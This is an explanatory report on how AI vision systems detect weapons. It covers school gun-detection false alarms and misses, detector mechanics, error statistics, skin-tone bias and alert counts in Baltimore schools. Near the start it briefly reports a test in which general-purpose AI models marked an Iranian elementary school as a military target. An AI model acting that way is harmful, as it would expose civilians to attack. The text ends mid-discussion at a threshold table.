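# How AI vision models misidentify weapons, and how such systems are tested and safeguarded

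## What weapon identification by AI is, and where it is used

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, software that searches camera footage for guns mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a firearm, and police handcuffed him and three friends, according to a lawsuit summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). Software from the same company raised no alert at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, where a 17-year-old killed one student and wounded another in January 2025. The company confirmed to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that this was because the pistol never came into view of the cameras running the software. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that many general-purpose AI models marked an elementary school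 in Minab, Iran, as a target on satellite images, in a test whose results came out in November 2026.

Weapon identification by AI is the use of software to judge whether an image shows a weapon or, in military work, a person, vehicle or building that counts as a target. Schools, hospitals and transit agencies buy it hoping to learn of a gun before the first shot, or within seconds of it. The technology drew wider attention in American schools after a gunman killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Armed forces adopted it separately. The US Department of Defense has used machine vision in its targeting since 2021, including in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and large language models came later, as Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out.

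### Three kinds of system

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label, such as "person" or "handgun", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score does not necessarily equal the probability that the label is correct. Visual gun detection applies such a model to footage from ordinary security cameras and sends an alert when it finds a visible firearm. Undark lists Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI as the main suppliers. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes trained its model on images of more than 100 types of firearm. The model runs the same search on every frame, without questions from a user.

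A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Their makers did not build them to find guns, and what they look for depends on the request. A user might ask whether the man in a photograph is armed. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, had the models mark and rank targets on a satellite image. A vision-language model can also refuse the request or answer that it cannot tell, whereas a standard object detector only returns boxes and scores.

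An AI agent is a model that acts on its own outputs by calling tools, for example to send an alert or steer a drone. The underlying model may be the same vision-language model, and only the use of its answer differs. In one of Vals AI's simulated drone surveys, the models reported whether people were visible below and chose where the drone would fly next. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a set of demonstrations and evaluations built with Andon Labs, measures whether models can fly a drone to locate something and follow it. Both are tests, and neither shows such an agent in use in a school or an army. They do show why agents need separate treatment, because an agent can act on an answer that nobody has read, whereas a person who asks a model a question reads the answer before anything happens.

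Evidence about one of these systems applies only partly to another. The Kenwood alarm provides a good deal of evidence about an object detector and the police response behind it, but very little about how Claude reads a satellite image. The reverse is true of the Minab result.

Some products detect weapons with sensors other than cameras. Evolv sells walk-through scanners for building entrances. People pass between two upright sensors, and a screen marks where on the body a weapon may be, even under clothing, as a demonstration pictured by Education Week (2025) shows. CurvePoint uses Wi-Fi sensing, which relies on how bodies and objects disturb radio signals. Such systems can in principle find a hidden weapon, which a camera cannot, but they can also miss one. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and later, police say, attacked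 a classmate with it. The case is useful for comparing products, but it is not evidence about vision models, because the scanner did not analyze an image of the knife.

News coverage and legislation often use one name for all of this. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) describes bills in at least three states that would require weapons detection in all public schools. The bills concern equipment at building entrances and would not require anyone to buy gun-detection software for cameras. Georgia's bill would let schools use ordinary metal detectors.

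### How to count the errors

Suppose that someone runs a detector on 1,000 images, 10 of which show a gun. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in the image | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No gun in the image | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 12 alerts for images without a gun are false alarms (false positives), and the 2 guns without an alert are missed weapons (false negatives). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of real weapons that trigger an alert, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

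Other figures from the same table sound much better. The detector handled 986 of the 1,000 images correctly, so a seller could advertise 98.6% accuracy. Software that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99%, but would miss every gun. The seller could also truthfully say that the detector raises a false alarm on only 1.2% of harmless images (12 out of 990), even though 60% of its alerts are false. A buyer who is given a single percentage therefore needs to ask whether it was calculated from all images, harmless images or alerts.

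The threshold is the confidence score above which the system raises an alert. Raising it removes both false and correct alerts. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarms in the table from 12 to 3 but also misses two more guns. Precision rises to 6 out of 9, or 67%, and recall falls to 60%. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. The right setting depends on how bad a missed gun is compared with a needless lockdown, which cannot be determined from the model.

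The result also depends on the base rate, which is the share of everything the system searches that contains a real weapon. The base rate is 1% in the table but far lower in footage from a school's cameras, so precision is lower there even with the same software.

These measures also work for military images, with "military target" in place of "gun". For example, a school that a model marks as a target is a false alarm. Errors are harder to count, though, because someone has to know the right answer for every image, and an image taken from above does not always show whether a building is a lawful target.

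Measuring precision and recall requires a set of images similar to those the system will process in use. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail before a failure does harm, and they may pick the hardest images or the most misleading instructions they can think of. Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but the percentage of failures in the exercise is not an estimate of how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

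### From the camera to the response

Weapon identification has five steps. A camera captures an image, a model scores it, the system flags it if the score passes a threshold, a person reviews the flag, and the police respond or some other action follows. An error can occur at any step, and a later step can sometimes stop it.

The system can only detect a weapon that the camera captures. Philadelphia's transit agency, SEPTA, did not extend its contract with ZeroEyes because its old analog cameras could not use the software, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). At Antioch the gun stayed out of view, so a better model would not have helped. The model labels what the camera captures and gives each label a score. At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes's software labelled a clarinet as a gun. The system then passes on labels that score above a threshold and drops the rest.

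In human review, a person looks at the image and confirms or cancels the alert. Suppliers arrange this differently. ZeroEyes employs military and police veterans to review alerts around the clock at an operations centre, according to a company press release (ZeroEyes, 2026). VOLT AI's reviewers watch the few seconds of video before and after the flagged moment. Omnilert's customers can check alerts themselves or pay Omnilert to do it. Baltimore County's school system chose to pay, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023).

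In the last step, the response, ZeroEyes sends police and school staff a description of the person, the type of gun and the last known location. Omnilert's product can also start automatic measures such as locking doors, and Omnilert (2023) advertises detection, human verification and notification as a single package. Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), which reprints a company release, puts the fastest time from detection to alert at three to five seconds, and the reviewer has to decide within that time.

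Several people in the chain could stop a false alarm: the reviewer, a school official, a police dispatcher and the officer at the scene. None of them is alerted when the software misses a weapon. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that its staff see no live video. The company says this protects privacy, which it does, but it also prevents reviewers from noticing a gun that the software has missed. Human review can therefore raise precision but not recall, and it lowers recall when a reviewer wrongly cancels a true alert.

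A correct decision at one step does not guarantee the right outcome at the next. In the Kenwood case, according to the lawsuit, the alert had been cancelled more than ten minutes before the police arrived, but the officers had not seen the cancellation.

### How widely it is used, and at what price

Nobody publishes a count of the schools that use visual gun detection. Undark, citing "limited data", reports that hundreds of school buildings are believed to have some type of AI weapons detection. That is probably too low, since Omnilert told the magazine that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software alone. Even so, 600 is less than 1% of the nearly 100,000 public schools in the United States. ZeroEyes is active in 43 states, according to Jacobs, and its customers include dozens of school districts in Florida. The company reports "thousands of locations", but these include shops,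 hospitals, offices and government sites as well as schools, and some are in Mexico, the Caribbean, Latin America and India.

Survey figures are higher but cover a broader category. Education Week (2026) surveyed 753 school staff, including 116 district leaders and 41 principals, between March and May 2026. Of these, 25% said that their district or school used AI camera monitoring to detect threats or fights, and 21% reported passive screening systems that find weapons without a metal detector (the two groups may overlap). The 25% would include respondents whose software detects only fights, so the share with gun detection is presumably smaller.

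Weapon detection software could spread to many more schools because it runs on cameras that most already own. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a federal figure that 93% of schools have security cameras. Using existing cameras also keeps the price down. Baltimore County's $2.66 million contract with Omnilert covers 7,000 cameras from August 2023 to May 2027, according to *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (The Baltimore Sun, 2023). Across the county's 180 campuses, that is just under $4,000 per campus, or about $100 per camera, each year. The district had first tried metal detectors in three schools and put their cost at about $132,000 per entrance, according to *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (WYPR, 2023). Equipping one entrance on every campus would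 have cost nearly $24 million, about nine times the Omnilert contract, not including staff.

Seminole County, the Florida district that includes the Oviedo school, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for its subscription. Two contracts are too few to establish a typical price, and districts do not always pay for the software themselves. Pennsylvania's crime commission gave ZeroEyes a $2 million grant to put its software into school districts across the state. The governor of Kansas vetoed money for ZeroEyes in 2024 out of concern that the bill favoured one supplier. By August 2026, a Kansas grant programme for firearm detection was paying for the company's software in Wamego, a district of four schools and just under 1,600 students.

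There is much less public data on how well the systems work than on their sales. ZeroEyes reports more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023. These are true positives, which belong in the cell with the 8 in the table above. Calculating precision would also require the number of false alarms, and calculating recall would require the number of missed weapons, but the company's announcement includes neither. Its spokesperson told Undark that the detections were of "fake and real guns", so an unknown share of them involved no danger of a shooting. Seminole County would not say whether its system had ever stopped a real threat.

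Even sales figures are missing for military use. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed this year to let the Pentagon use their technology on classified work, according to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV, while Anthropic's models have largely left defence platforms after a dispute over terms of use. Opinio Juris argues that adoption has far outpaced the ability to test such models for real-world use. Vals AI's test does not fill that gap, because it did not measure targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows, and its researchers had no access to the versions some companies tailor for government.

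## How a gun detector turns a camera image into an alert, and why it takes harmless objects for guns

Real-time object detection today relies largely on the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of models, which find and label every object in an image in a single pass. *YOLO26* (2025), a paper on one of the latest versions, traces the design to a 2016 proposal by Joseph Redmon and colleagues. Many earlier detectors took longer because they first picked out regions that might hold an object and then classified each one. The companies that sell gun detection to schools may use something else. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes most commercial surveillance products as black boxes that users can neither inspect nor tune. Research detectors are therefore the best available guide to how the commercial ones probably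 work.

### From frame to alert

Suppose a student with a phone in his hand walks past a school corridor camera that records 1920×1080 pixels. The software takes single frames from the video and shrinks each one to the size that the network accepts. Dumitru and Spînu use 640×640 pixels, as do Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026, *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*). Corral-Sanz, Barreiro-Garrido and colleagues (2024, *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*) shrink to 416×416, keep the proportions of the picture and fill the rest of the square with black.

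The network then computes features by sliding small filters across the image. Each filter produces a high number wherever the image matches its pattern. Filters in the first layers match edges and corners. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a dark L-shape next to a hand. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the filters by adjusting them picture by picture until the boxes that people have drawn around weapons get high scores and everything else gets low ones.

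In its last stage, YOLOv8, the version used in both 2026 detectors, lays three grids over the shrunken frame. Each cell covers 8×8 pixels in the finest grid, 16×16 in the middle one and 32×32 in the coarsest, so that the model can find both small and large objects. The model predicts a box for each cell and scores it for every available label. A 640×640 image produces 8,400 candidate boxes, nearly all with scores close to zero. The model can only use labels that were in its training data. Dumitru and Spînu's detector has just one, "weapon", so it can only label the student's phone a weapon or leave it unlabelled.

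Neighbouring cells often propose almost the same box. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes overlap, using a ratio that engineers call intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Suppose two 16×12-pixel boxes both surround the phone and the hand, one scoring 0.81 and the other 0.64. The second is 3 pixels further right and 1 pixel lower. The boxes share 13 × 11 = 143 pixels and together cover 192 + 192 − 143 = 241 pixels, so their IoU, the shared area divided by the total area, is 143 ÷ 241, or 0.59. If the software's IoU limit is 0.5, it keeps the box that scored 0.81 and deletes the other. This step is called non-maximum suppression. Some newer versions of YOLO, such as YOLOv10, learn to produce one box per object and skip it.

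Finally, the software drops every box that scores below the threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more weapons. Some systems also check further frames before raising an alert. Dumitru and Spînu's system accepts a weapon only if the score exceeds 0.7 and the box persists over several frames. In their one test clip with a weapon, this took 3.2 seconds from the moment the weapon appeared. SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada that summarises its work in *Weapons detection for security and video surveillance*, developed a system that predicts the path of a suspected handgun from frame to frame. It raised 80% fewer false alarms than a detector that processes each image separately.

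Confirmation works well against brief errors, such as a shadow that looks like a barrel for a tenth of a second. It should help less with a phone that the student holds steadily, because the next frame is nearly the same picture. Dumitru and Spînu report that their checks cut false alarms for fire and smoke from 52% to 4%, but they give no such figure for weapons.

Researchers also use IoU to score detectors. A box normally counts as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5. They then compute average precision (AP), which summarizes the precision at every level of recall in one number, here on a scale from 0 to 100. AP can be used to compare detectors on the same images, or one detector on different images, but an AP of 90 does not mean that 90% of alerts are right.

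### How many pixels a handgun fills

If the corridor camera has a wide-angle lens with a horizontal view of 90 degrees, then at a distance of *d* metres it captures a strip 2 × *d* × tan 45° = 2*d* metres wide, spread across 1,920 pixels. The handgun in this example is 20 cm long and 14 cm high, seen from the side.

| Distance | Width of view | Gun in the full frame | Gun after shrinking to 640 pixels wide |
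|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 m | 38×27 pixels | 13×9 pixels |
| 15 m | 30 m | 13×9 pixels | 4×3 pixels |
| 30 m | 60 m | 6×4 pixels | 2×1 pixels |

Shrinking the image divides the gun's length and height by three, so the gun loses eight ninths of its pixels before the network processes it. A gun at 5 metres is then as small as a gun at 15 metres was in the original. At 15 metres, the shrunken gun fills about a fifth of one cell in YOLOv8's finest grid. It measures about 4×3 pixels, and a phone 15 cm long would measure about 3×1.5, so the network has very little detail to distinguish them, and at 30 metres the gun is too small to recognise.

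A different lens changes these numbers a lot. With a 30-degree view, the gun at 15 metres would be 48 pixels long in the full frame and 16 after shrinking, but the camera would see a strip 8 metres wide instead of 30. A 4K camera doesn't help if the software still shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide. Engineers can instead cut the 1920×1080 frame into six overlapping tiles and search each at full resolution, which takes about six times the computing.

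Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CCTV-Gun*, a benchmark for handgun detection, measured the guns in footage. Guns averaged 47 pixels in 1920×1080 frames of a staged attack, about the size at which the camera in the table would record a gun 4 metres away. They averaged 16 pixels in 320×240 recordings of real robberies and shootings. On these crime recordings, five detectors reached an AP of 86.5 to 89.5 for people but only 43.4 to 57.4 for handguns. The blur and lighting were the same for both, so the guns' small size is a likely reason for the gap, though hands also hid many of them.

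The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap. If a detector puts its box around a 13×9-pixel gun one pixel too far right and one too low, the IoU is 0.70 and the box counts as correct. The same error on a 4×3-pixel gun gives an IoU of 0.33, which counts as both a false alarm and a missed weapon, even though a guard would have received a useful alert in either case.

### Blur, noise and light

Corral-Sanz and colleagues took a YOLOv5 detector trained on clean images and tested it on degraded ones. It found 74.1% of handguns in 892 clean test images and 65.9% under the strongest blur. Noise did far more harm. When the researchers turned 1% of the pixels white or black, handgun recall fell to 40.8%, and at 5% it fell to 5.0%. Handgun precision stayed at 87% or above throughout the noise test, so this kind of noise made the detector miss guns rather than mistake other objects for them.

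A single black square covering 30% of the image, by contrast, raised the number of false positives from 73 to 240. The study counts a badly placed box around a real gun as a false positive, and every image in its collection contains a firearm. It therefore could not measure how often the detector raises an alarm over a harmless scene, and the result does not mean that false alarms in a school would triple. Scattered white and black dots are also only a rough imitation of what a camera produces in a dim corridor.

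The better evidence on false alarms comes from the SCI2S group, which found that detectors with good scores on sharp benchmark images still produce many false positives in low-quality video. This is consistent with how detail is lost when an object covers few pixels. The features that distinguish a pistol from a phone, such as a trigger guard, disappear first, while the dark oblong in a hand remains. Strong light can also remove details. The group found that reflections from knife blades blur the blades' outlines, so it darkened the images and adjusted their contrast, both when training the detector and when using it.

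### The hand around the object

A person holding a pistol covers much of it with their hand, so a box drawn around the gun contains mostly fingers. In many of the crime-scene images that Yellapragada and colleagues collected, only the barrel is visible, as a thin rectangle. Training rewards the detector for using any pattern that is common in such boxes and rare elsewhere, so a bent wrist or an outstretched arm can raise the score along with the barrel. People bend their wrists the same way when they hold a phone or a wallet at that angle, so the detector can mistake these objects for guns. SCI2S built an image dataset for this problem, with six objects that people handle in similar ways: a pistol, a knife, a smartphone, a banknote, a purse and a card.

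Several groups deliberately use body pose to help detect weapons. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) describes a detector that combines the person's pose with the weapon's appearance. Rastogi (2025) takes the same approach in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, and argues that methods using only one of the two typically have high rates of both false positives and false negatives in public spaces. A method from SCI2S uses pose to find the hands, then searches there for weapons so that it misses fewer of them. This may not reduce false alarms, because people also hold phones and wallets in their hands.

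This makes it plausible that ordinary detectors rely on the hand, but the evidence is indirect. Corral-Sanz and colleagues cite a comparison of three detectors in which adding information about the grip consistently helped only one, YOLOv3. A more direct test would be to paint out the gun, leave the hand, and check whether the detector's score stays high.

### Training pictures that do not look like camera footage

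*Real-time gun detection in CCTV* (Salazar González, Zaccaro and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a gun detector's accuracy depends on its training pictures. The University of Seville team filmed a mock attack with three of the university's security cameras and kept the footage from one, at a building entrance, for testing. A detector trained on 2,700 gun photographs scored an average precision (AP) of 88.1 on other photographs from the same collection, but 11.2 on the entrance footage.

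The best mixture of training data added computer-generated scenes and frames from the other two cameras, and raised the score to 40.8. With a threshold of 0.99, that model found 250 of the 1,513 weapons at the entrance, or 17%.

The same study also ran the experiment in reverse. A detector trained only on the camera frames found one of the 304 guns in a set of close-up photographs, which are about as easy as gun pictures get. This suggests that the problem is the mismatch between training and test images, not just the difficulty of security footage. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* explains the mismatch by noting that most public handgun collections show the weapon in profile, filling the picture, against a plain background.

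Yellapragada and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure. They trained detectors on two collections of camera footage and tested them on a third. On recordings of real crimes, the AP for handguns was between 43.4 and 57.4 when the detectors were trained on other images from the same collection, but only between 3.7 and 11.7 when they were trained on the other two collections. A school's footage is like the third collection, unless the supplier has trained the model on very similar footage. The detectors tested date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones may perform better, but that has to be measured on unfamiliar cameras.

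### Too few look-alike images

A detector learns what is not a gun only from the parts of its training pictures that show something else. If hardly any of them show a person holding an umbrella, training does little to teach it to score umbrellas low. Many collections contain few pictures without guns. Of the 2,857 images that Yellapragada and colleagues took from one source, only five show no handgun, and of the 1,616 from the crime recordings, only 19 show none.

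The Seville team tested for this by running its detectors on 20,260 frames from the entrance camera on an ordinary day without weapons. The model trained only on photographs produced 615 false detections, and the one that was best at finding weapons produced 209. It mistook bicycles, phones and keys, among other objects, for weapons. All of these detections had scores above 0.99, so even a very high score doesn't guarantee that the object is a weapon.

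In July 2026, Dumitru and Spînu, of the Military Technical Academy in Bucharest, published a framework that tried to prevent detectors from mistaking harmless objects for weapons. They combined two public collections into 14,336 images. One collection also contained 2,071 labelled smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards. The researchers deleted these labels but kept the pictures as background. If the network marks a wallet as a weapon during training, that counts as a mistake, and the network's filters are adjusted so that wallets get lower weapon scores.

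The detector reached a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 test images, 444 of which showed no weapon. Dumitru and Spînu credit the look-alike images for the high precision. They may be right, but we can't tell how much the look-alikes contributed because they did not train a second model without them. SCI2S offers firmer support for the general idea. It added a second model that compares each suspected weapon with the other objects in its six-object collection, and found fewer false positives than with a single detector.

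No list of look-alikes can be complete. Phones, banknotes, wallets and cards are sensible choices, but the Oviedo alarm involved a clarinet and the Kenwood one a crisp packet, though people have offered several explanations for the Kenwood case. A supplier can, and probably should, add each new false alarm to the training data, which will help with that object and similar ones. Some objects missing from the training data will still cause false alarms, even if nobody alters them to fool the system.

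### One label for guns, knives and clubs

Dumitru and Spînu use a single label for firearms, knives and blunt objects such as baseball bats. They argue that the presence of a weapon matters more than its type, and that a model with one label cannot confuse a pistol with a rifle. This is reasonable if every weapon leads to the same response, but a school should not respond to someone carrying a baseball bat to practice as it would to someone carrying a gun.

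The broad label also makes the scores hard to interpret. Of the 12,592 weapon boxes in the study's data, 5,018 (about 40%) show a firearm. The 94.3% is therefore the precision for all weapons together, not for guns alone, and the study does not report how precision differs between guns, knives and clubs. The broad label may also make false alarms more likely, because a detector that has to recognize both rifles and bats must accept a wide range of long, thin shapes, and umbrellas and clarinets are long and thin too. The study did not test this.

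Mandal and colleagues used three labels and scored each separately. Guns reached an AP of 91.9, knives 78.5 and blunt objects 75.4, a gap that a single overall figure would have hidden. Kambhatla, Islam and Ahmed (2025) also favour separate labels in *ArmFormer*, arguing that the type of weapon determines its range and what response would be proportionate. "Rifle" is also more useful than "weapon" to a human reviewer with a few seconds to decide. The three studies used different images, so it remains unclear whether separate labels also reduce false alarms.

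### Scores from 2025 and 2026, and cameras the models had not seen

The recent scores look much better than those from Seville, but whether they mean the problem has gone away depends partly on where the test images came from. Yellapragada and colleagues' figures in this table are for the crime recordings.

| Study | Images | Result | Test on unseen cameras? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumitru and Spînu | 14,336 from two public collections | Precision 94.3%, recall 90.2% | No, test images from the same collections |
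| Mandal and colleagues | 7,959, of which 336 from the team's own phone videos | Precision 85.7%, recall 75.7% | No, validation images from the same data |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | 8,097 from an online image collection and a database of film firearms | Mean IoU 80.6% | No, test images from the same data |
| Yellapragada and colleagues | 7,767 from three sets of camera footage | Handgun AP 43.4–57.4 within one set, 3.7–11.7 across sets | Yes |
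| Salazar González and colleagues | Photographs, camera frames and computer-generated scenes | AP 88.1 on similar photographs, 11.2–40.8 at a new camera | Yes |

None of the three recent detectors was given the test on which the older ones did badly. Dumitru and Spînu write that their detector's scores on the validation and test images are nearly identical, and take this as a sign of good generalisation. The similar scores show that the model did not merely memorise its training images, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a new building with different lighting and camera angles, because all the images come from the same two collections. The paper also puts the share of missed weapons at about 7%, although a recall of 90.2% means that the detector missed 9.8%.

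Mandal and colleagues had no separate test set. They used 1,588 validation images to compare the model after 50 and 100 rounds of training, chose the later version because it did better, and reported its score on those same images. That tends to inflate the chosen version's score, though probably only slightly with two candidates. Their 336 pictures of rods and sticks come from 15 scenes filmed with one phone. The team ran the complete system on a live camera, but published a screenshot and no error counts.

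*ArmFormer* marks the individual pixels that belong to a weapon, while the others draw a box around it. Its score is the average IoU between those pixels and the ones marked in the reference images. Kambhatla and colleagues removed background clutter from their pictures before training, which makes the images less like a crowded school corridor.

### The thermometer experiment

If a detector picks up patterns from around the object, the colour of the hand holding it could be one of them. In April 2020 the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch tested this on Google Vision Cloud, a service that labels whole images. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person with a hand-held thermometer "gun", and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". In a second trial, it labelled a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", then labelled the same photograph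 "monocular" after a salmon-coloured tint was added over the hand.

Google changed the service within days, and the "gun" label disappeared. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* quotes Tracy Frey, a Google director, who called the result unacceptable and apologised for any harm. She wrote that Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft, tested the service on several images of her own and thought it might be inaccurate without being statistically biased.

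The trial with the tint is the stronger of the two, because everything else in the photograph stayed the same. It shows that changing the colour of the hand was enough to change the label in that image. But a single image can't establish whether the service mistook harmless objects for guns more often in dark hands than in light ones. The tint may also have altered the contrast between hand and thermometer, in which case a dark glove might have had a similar effect.

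A proper test would need many objects, many hands and many images. If the true false-alarm rates were 2% for one group and 4% for the other, a study would need roughly 1,100 images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A handful of images, as in both AlgorithmWatch's check and Balayn's, could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

AlgorithmWatch suspects that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training pictures, which would explain the result, but outsiders could not inspect those pictures. Google responded by adjusting the confidence scores. According to Kayser-Bril in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the service now shows "gun" only when the confidence score is very high. This reduces false gun labels for everyone but leaves any link between skin colour and score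 in place. Kayser-Bril adds that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

There is still little evidence on how error rates in camera-based gun detection vary by skin tone. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told AlgorithmWatch that most weapon-recognition tools resemble Google's service and "could easily have the same biases", but this was an informed guess. Salazar González and colleagues, Dumitru and Spînu, and Mandal and colleagues do not break down their errors by the skin tone of the person in the picture. The thermometer result is a good reason to demand this breakdown from suppliers, who could begin with the frames that triggered their own false alarms.

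## How many alerts are false, and how many weapons are missed

Even a detector that rarely mistakes a phone for a gun can produce mostly false alarms, because school cameras record phones all day but almost never record a visible gun. The share of its alerts that are false depends on the recall, the base rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless images that trigger an alert.

### Calculating precision from the base rate

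Call the recall *r*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*. If the software examines *N* images, *b* × *N* of them show a gun, and *r* × *b* × *N* of those trigger a correct alert. The remaining (1 − *b*) × *N* images are harmless, and *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of those trigger a false alarm. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

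This is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause (here a gun) given an observed effect (an alert). For the detector in the earlier invented table, with a recall of 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 12 ÷ 990 and a base rate of 1%, the formula gives a precision of 40%, the same as in the table. If only one image in 100,000 shows a gun, the same detector has a precision of 0.07%, or about one correct alert in 1,500.

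A large school district has a base rate closer to the second figure, or lower. Suppose a district runs software with a recall of 0.9 on 9,500 cameras, each camera produces one false alarm every 1,000 days, and two guns come into view each year. The 9,500 is a reported camera count for Baltimore County, and the other numbers are invented.

- False alarms: 9,500 cameras × 365 days ÷ 1,000 = about 3,470 a year
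- Correct alerts: 2 guns × 0.9 = 1.8 a year
- Precision: 1.8 ÷ (3,470 + 1.8) = 0.05%, or one alert in about 1,900

By most standards this is a very good detector. It finds nine out of ten guns, and each camera has no false alarms on 99.9% of days. Raising the recall from 0.9 to 1.0 would add one correct alert every five years. For half of the alerts to be correct, false alarms would have to fall to 1.8 a year across the whole district, or one per camera every 5,300 years.

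The next table shows how the precision changes with the two numbers that matter most.

| One false alarm per camera every | 2 visible guns a year | 20 visible guns a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 days | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 days | 4.9% | 34% |

Research detectors fall far short of even the top row when they judge single frames. The University of Seville model that was best at finding weapons made about one false detection in every 97 frames without weapons. At one frame per second, one false alarm per camera every 1,000 days is one in 86 million frames. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because one parked bicycle can cause false detections in hundreds of frames in a row, and a well-designed system would send a single alert for them. Still, a supplier needs much more than a good single-frame detector to reach that rate.

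### Alert counts from Baltimore County

The most detailed field figures come from Baltimore County, where Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after the Kenwood alarm. The Baltimore Banner reported that staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought Omnilert's software in 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The investigators counted 9,500 cameras, while the district says it has more than 7,000.

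Before these alerts reached the school district, Omnilert's monitoring stage had removed 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). So out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 led to a call to the police. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 alerts over two years, and the 96% holds for the whole period, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects, or about 68 a day.

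In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Lon Engel, a lawyer for the Kenwood students, gave a higher figure of 12 false positives a day in the county. This is a claim by one side in a lawsuit. It would mean nearly 8,800 false positives in two years, or one per camera roughly every 790 days, which is close to the rate in the invented example. If Engel means alerts that reached the district, the software itself would be raising about 300 flags a day.

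The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. This does not quite support the claim in the students' complaint that more than 99% were false positives, because it does not measure how many alerts showed a gun. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. When a board member asked what the cameras had found, the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, mentioned water guns (WYPR, 2024). An alert for a realistic water gun is a false alarm for the police, but the software has arguably worked correctly, since nobody can expect it to tell a good replica from a pistol on a corridor camera.

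The figure can also make the system look better than it is, because an alert that leads to a police response may still be false. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* describes how an Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, in November 2025. Students had to move while crews searched the school, and the officers found no threat. Calculating precision would require separate counts of real guns, replicas and harmless objects among the alerts. The precision of the alerts sent to the district could be well under 1% if only real guns count as correct, and several times higher if replicas count too.

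Neither the 96% nor the 1% counts guns that the software never flagged.

### Walk-through scanners in Baltimore City

The neighbouring school system, Baltimore City, uses Evolv's walk-through scanners in 27 high schools. The scanners are a useful comparison because weapons are also very rare among the people scanned. But they are a different kind of sensor, so their error rates don't measure how well a vision model recognises a pistol.

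School officials told a city council committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is 4,200 alerts a morning, or about 156 per school, and roughly 756,000 over a 180-day school year. Laptops, cans and drink containers cause nearly all of them. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing.

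The precision is therefore close to zero, lower than any figure reported for Baltimore County. But a false alarm at a scanner normally leads to a bag check. If each check takes a minute, the 27 schools spend a total of 70 staff hours on them every morning. This is expensive and annoying, but much less dangerous than sending armed officers to a teenager holding a snack.

### Moving the threshold

In the invented district with 9,500 cameras and two visible guns a year, different thresholds might give these results. The middle row is the original example.

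| Threshold | False alarms a year | Recall | Correct alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 347 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3,470 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 34,700 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

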